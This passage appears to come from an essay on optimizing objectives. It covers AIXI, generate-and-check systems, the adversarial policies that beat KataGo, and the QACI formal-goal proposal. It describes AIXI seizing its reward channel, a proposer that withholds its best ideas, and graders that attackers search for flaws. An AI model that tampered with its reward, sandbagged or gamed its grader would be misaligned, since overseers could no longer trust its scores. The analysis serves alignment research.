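2. Give each of these programs a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. For every possible plan, work out the total reward each program would produce up to some final step, and average these totals using the weights.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, then repeat the process with the new observation and reward.

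If $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits and $R_q(\pi)$ is the total reward it would produce under plan $\pi$, the best plan is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}R_q(\pi).$$

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. AIXI gives the shorter one four times the weight of the longer, so they count for 80% and 20%. Plan A would earn 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, an average of 0.8. Plan B would earn 0.5 under the shorter and 3 under the longer, an average of 1.0, so AIXI follows plan B.

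No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so the first step never finishes. Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The computation it needs still doubles with every bit added to the length limit, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

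AIXI also maximizes the wrong kind of quantity for many purposes, because $R_q$ is the sum of the numbers that arrive through the reward channel. Suppose a camera inspects an arrangement of points and a computer sends AIXI the score. A good arrangement earns 0.7 per step, while taking over the computer and sending the channel's maximum value earns 1. If AIXI predicts both outcomes correctly, it takes over the computer, because it maximizes the numbers it receives, not the quality of the arrangement.

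The point problem has an easy fix. The coordinates are the agent's own output, so code can compute $U$ directly from them without a reward channel. This doesn't work for an objective about the outside world, such as the number of diamonds in existence, because the code would have to find the diamonds inside each program $q$, and every program may represent the world differently.

### Generate and check

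A practical system can keep the exact evaluation of $U$ without the exhaustive search. A learned proposer produces $K$ candidates, a program computes $U$ for each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Similarly, proof checkers verify the proofs that theorem provers propose, AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores candidate programs, and safeguards check the individual steps that learned optimizers propose.

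If the program computes $U$ correctly and the proposer can't tamper with it, the reported score is correct. This holds for any proposer, even one that seeks reward or has some other goal of its own. The result is also at least as good as everything else in the batch, so designers who add the best known solution to the batch will never get a worse one.

The system doesn't guarantee that the result is the maximum. A proposer that has learned to use square grids will suggest the 7-by-7 grid for 49 points every time. The program will correctly report a smallest distance of 1/6, and more samples will never produce the better arrangement. In general, if each independent proposal has a probability $q$ of being good enough, the probability that at least one of $K$ proposals is good enough is

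$$1-(1-q)^K .$$

For a 95% chance of success, the system needs 2,995 proposals if $q$ is 0.001 and about 3 million if $q$ is one in a million. Usually nobody knows $q$. A proposer could also withhold its best ideas, and the scores of the proposals it did submit would not reveal this.

To prove that a result is optimal, the system also needs an upper bound. For five points, the proof with four smaller squares shows that no arrangement can exceed √2/2, so a candidate with that score must be optimal. If the bound is higher than the best score found, that score can be improved by at most the difference.

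The check also doesn't cover anything that $U$ leaves out. A sorting program that secretly sends a copy of the list to a stranger still meets a specification that covers only the output. When several candidates have the same score, the check doesn't limit which of them the proposer submits.

### Go programs search with learned estimates

A generate-and-check system needs the value of $U$ when it chooses. In Go, the rules determine the winner exactly, but only at the end of the game, which may be more than 200 moves away. Go programs therefore combine an exact model of the rules with a learned estimate of who will win.

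KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, works this way. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The network learned to do this from games KataGo played against itself. The search starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. Each repetition of this process is called a visit, and KataGo makes many visits before choosing a move.

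The program explicitly searches for a winning move, so nobody has to guess whether winning is its objective. But its search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it mostly maximizes an estimate of $U$.

In smaller games, the resulting errors can be measured with an exact solver. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs of this type and compared their moves with perfect play. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves matched the solver's, and each of 60 games contained at least one mistake. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the solver also prefers quick wins, so a slower winning move would count as a mistake. But in an example game, the program repeatedly gave up a winning position.

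They also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square of a grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On square boards, where a simple copying strategy wins, the program matched the solver on every winning turn in the example games. On a 9-by-10 board, it got the first move wrong in all 60 games. After the solver's answers were added to its training, the program played 34 of 60 games perfectly on this board and all 60 on a 10-by-11 board. It still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions on the larger board.

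### Weak players that beat KataGo

Go is too large to solve exactly, so researchers look for opponents that expose a program's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was then ahead under the formal scoring rules that KataGo was trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

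They repeated the training against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

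The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. KataGo could therefore have won nearly all of these games, so its regret was close to the maximum. More search helped, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million visits and 72% of another 50 when it used 10 million. A search of 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

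One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The attack has also worked against several other top programs.

These games are evidence of a flaw in KataGo's learned estimate, not in its goal. The program has the correct rules and searches for a win, but it misjudges which groups of stones are safe. This error also misdirects the search, because when the estimate rates its ring as safe, the program is less likely to examine the moves that threaten it.

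### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which this attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups.

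The table shows the win rates of new ring-capturing adversaries against each program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
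| After nine rounds, against the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but none of them removed the weakness. The transformer result makes the local-rule explanation unlikely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. Large rings rarely occur in such games, so the network has little chance to learn about them.

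Another adversary exploited a different weakness, getting the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. The network makes this mistake even though it receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. The attack was less effective against deeper search.

Defending against a known attack took little computation, but small changes to the shape of the ring, which made no real difference to human players, defeated the defence. The researchers suggest training against many more attacks, or replacing self-play with methods that maintain a varied population of opponents. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a related approach in chess. It explains that ordinary search tends to avoid tricky positions, so self-play never corrects the network's mistakes about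 them. The new method steers practice games towards positions that the network misjudges. It is meant to reduce the computation needed for training, and has not been tested as a defence against adversaries in Go.

강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, also beat a Go program, KataGo, two games to one in July 2026. He probably did not use the same kind of attack. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead.

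A month later, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, said that people could now beat the best programs by playing chaotic moves that look foolish, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him from a livestream. This is a player's opinion, not a measured result, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues' Go expert had achieved.

### Replacing the estimate with a proof

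A search can solve some parts of Go exactly. In a life-and-death problem, one player has to save a group of stones whatever the opponent does. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a network suggests moves, but the search stops only when it has proved that the group lives. The search also proves which area of the board matters, so it can ignore the opponent's moves elsewhere.

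The better version of the program solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each. The network sometimes evaluated positions incorrectly. In one problem, it rated a poor move too highly, and an earlier version of the program spent about 300,000 search steps on that move before finding a better one. The mistake slowed the search but did not make the answer wrong. If the search runs out of time, the problem remains unsolved.

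The program also followed its objective more literally than a person would. For one problem, it found a move that the book lists as a failure because the group survives with less territory than it could have. The program's objective was survival, so its answer was correct. For another problem, the book gives only one correct first move, but the program proved that a second one also works.

### Objectives about the physical world

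Go has known rules and a score that a short program can compute, but an objective about the physical world has neither. Suppose $U$ is the number of diamonds in the world. If the code meant to compute $U$ counts diamonds in images from the system's camera, the system can raise its score by pointing the camera at a photograph of diamonds. Its score also falls whenever the camera turns away from diamonds, though $U$ has not changed.

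The code could instead count the diamonds in the system's internal model of the world. But a learned model consists of numbers without labels, so the designers would have to know which numbers represent diamonds. Further learning might also change the representation. If the system replaced its concept of atoms with a better theory of physics, the old code could count something else.

Errors in the model matter more when the system compares many plans. Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to compare 1,000 bridge designs that would all carry the same load. If the simulator's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the best-looking design will appear, on average, about 3.2 tonnes stronger than it is. With a million designs, that average rises to about 4.9 tonnes. The engineer loses nothing here, because the designs are equally good. But if a flaw in the simulator makes it overestimate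 the strength of some designs, the search will tend to choose those over stronger bridges.

### QACI, a goal made only of mathematics

Tamsin Leake's research programme, formal-goal alignment, tries to avoid having to find the concepts of diamonds or human values inside a learned model. It aims to write down a goal, entirely in mathematics, that would lead to good results if a system maximized it, and to build a system that does maximize it.

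Leake and Persson, of the research organization Orthogonal, wrote out a candidate for the first part, called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). In the real world, someone stores a long, unique file on a computer, which serves as the question. A person then has a certain period in which to store a second file with an answer. The goal depends on what this person would have answered if the first file had contained something else. In simplified form, its definition has five steps:

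1. Consider every universe that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. Look for the question file in these universes. Two other large files, full of data about our world, help to identify the right place.
3. Imagine replacing the question file with another of the same length that contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions".
4. Find the answer that would follow, and read it as a mathematical function that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1.
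5. Combine the functions from all the universes and locations.

If the last step is a simple weighted average, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_h w_h\,u_h(a),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the universe and the file's location in it, $w_h$ is its weight, and $u_h$ is the function in the answer. The answer can also use the same machinery to put further questions to the person, so a hard problem could get much more than one period of thought.

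The definition refers only to programs and strings of bits, not to people, diamonds or values. It locates a file using pairs of programs. One program separates a state of the universe into the file and everything else, and the other combines everything else with a different file. The definition gives more weight to shorter and faster pairs. Supporters regard this as much easier than specifying a diamond, because a sufficiently long and unusual file is the same string of bits under any theory of physics.

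The system's final step is to run AI(Score), where AI is a program that takes any scoring function as input and returns an action predicted to score highly. Such a program would make a formal goal useful, but Leake and Persson assume it exists and don't explain how to build it.

### Can a system maximize a function it can't compute?

The most common objection to QACI is that no computer could simulate all these universes. *The formal goal is a pointer*, an essay posted in April 2024, replies that the system only needs to work out what the definition implies, without carrying it out. For example, we can know that the first trillion odd numbers sum to 10²⁴ without adding them up, because the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is always $n^2$. Similarly, a very capable AI might conclude that QACI amounts to human values, and then act on its own good understanding of them.

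This answers the objection that the definition takes too much computation to run, but it gives up the main advantage of generate-and-check, which is that a program can compute the true score of any action. A system that pursued QACI would have to rely on its own estimate of what the person would have answered, and it would never learn the true score of anything it did. KataGo's estimates were wrong about large rings even though it had played millions of games and received the exact result of each one.

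One reader of the essay asked how the system would avoid a catastrophic mistake before it was intelligent enough to understand its goal. The essay's author suggested adapting an existing proposal for cautious action, but had no worked-out answer. The same reader asked what would happen if the person who answered the question had bad values or made mistakes. The author was 60% confident that nearly all people would converge on the same values if they were rational enough, and acknowledged that it would be a huge problem if they didn't.

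### Would capable systems have a fixed objective at all?

Some researchers reject the assumption that capable systems will have a separate, hand-written objective. A planner has to evaluate imagined futures, and nobody knows how to write code that does this for a complicated goal in the real world. Designers will therefore train a reward model on examples, much as Go programs learn to estimate who is winning. Such a model can misjudge unfamiliar situations, and the planner will tend to choose plans that the model overrates. But people could correct the model with more examples once the system is in use. The reward model might also generalize about as well as the system's other abilities, since it would use the same kind of network.

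On this view, a planner that optimizes too hard against its reward model will choose incoherent plans instead of competently pursuing some strange goal. The evidence for this is mixed. Noise in a reward model could lead to incoherent plans, but Egashira and colleagues' models learned consistent bad habits from consistent errors in a verifier, and KataGo repeatedly made the same kind of mistake across games. The argument also applies only to goals that code can't evaluate, since a program can check a proof or measure the distance between two points without a learned reward model.

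Alex Turner objects to the strategy of writing down a good objective and then making a system pursue exactly that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argues that each of these steps is probably harder than the original problem of getting an AI to behave well.

The first half requires a grading procedure that stays accurate even when a very intelligent system searches it for errors. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will have inputs that get high scores for the wrong reasons. A system that cares about the grade will look for those inputs, but one that cares about diamonds has no reason to. In QACI, for example, Leake and Persson had to add a cryptographic signature to the answers and a preference for files close to the expected time, partly so that an attacker could not plant a fake file for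 the formula to find.

The second half requires a system that pursues only this objective. Turner points out that people don't pursue only the reward signals in their own brains. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends isn't maximizing any such signal. Turner expects trained systems to acquire many values as well, and thinks it may be enough if some of them are good. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws.

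Turner's argument against robust grading depends on the task being hard to evaluate, so it has little force for theorem proving with a sound proof checker, which accepts only correct proofs. His argument against exact pursuit does apply to formal objectives, and it gives reason to doubt that training will produce a system whose only goal is $U$. Generate-and-check doesn't need such a system, because a proposer with many other goals can still produce a proof that passes.

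Supporters of formal goals have responded to some of these concerns by changing QACI to score actions instead of whole futures, partly so that a weaker system could produce something modest, such as written advice. They also argue that a goal stated in mathematics would keep its meaning as the system's concepts changed, whereas one stated in learned concepts might not.

The programme has produced a detailed definition but no working system. Leake and Persson believe most of the critical details are in place, but they marked their rule for combining the scoring functions as tentative and left the required hash function undefined. The maximizer is much further from completion. When asked how reinforcement learning fits into the plan, *The formal goal is a pointer*'s author wrote "I have no idea" how Leake intended to train the system that would pursue QACI.
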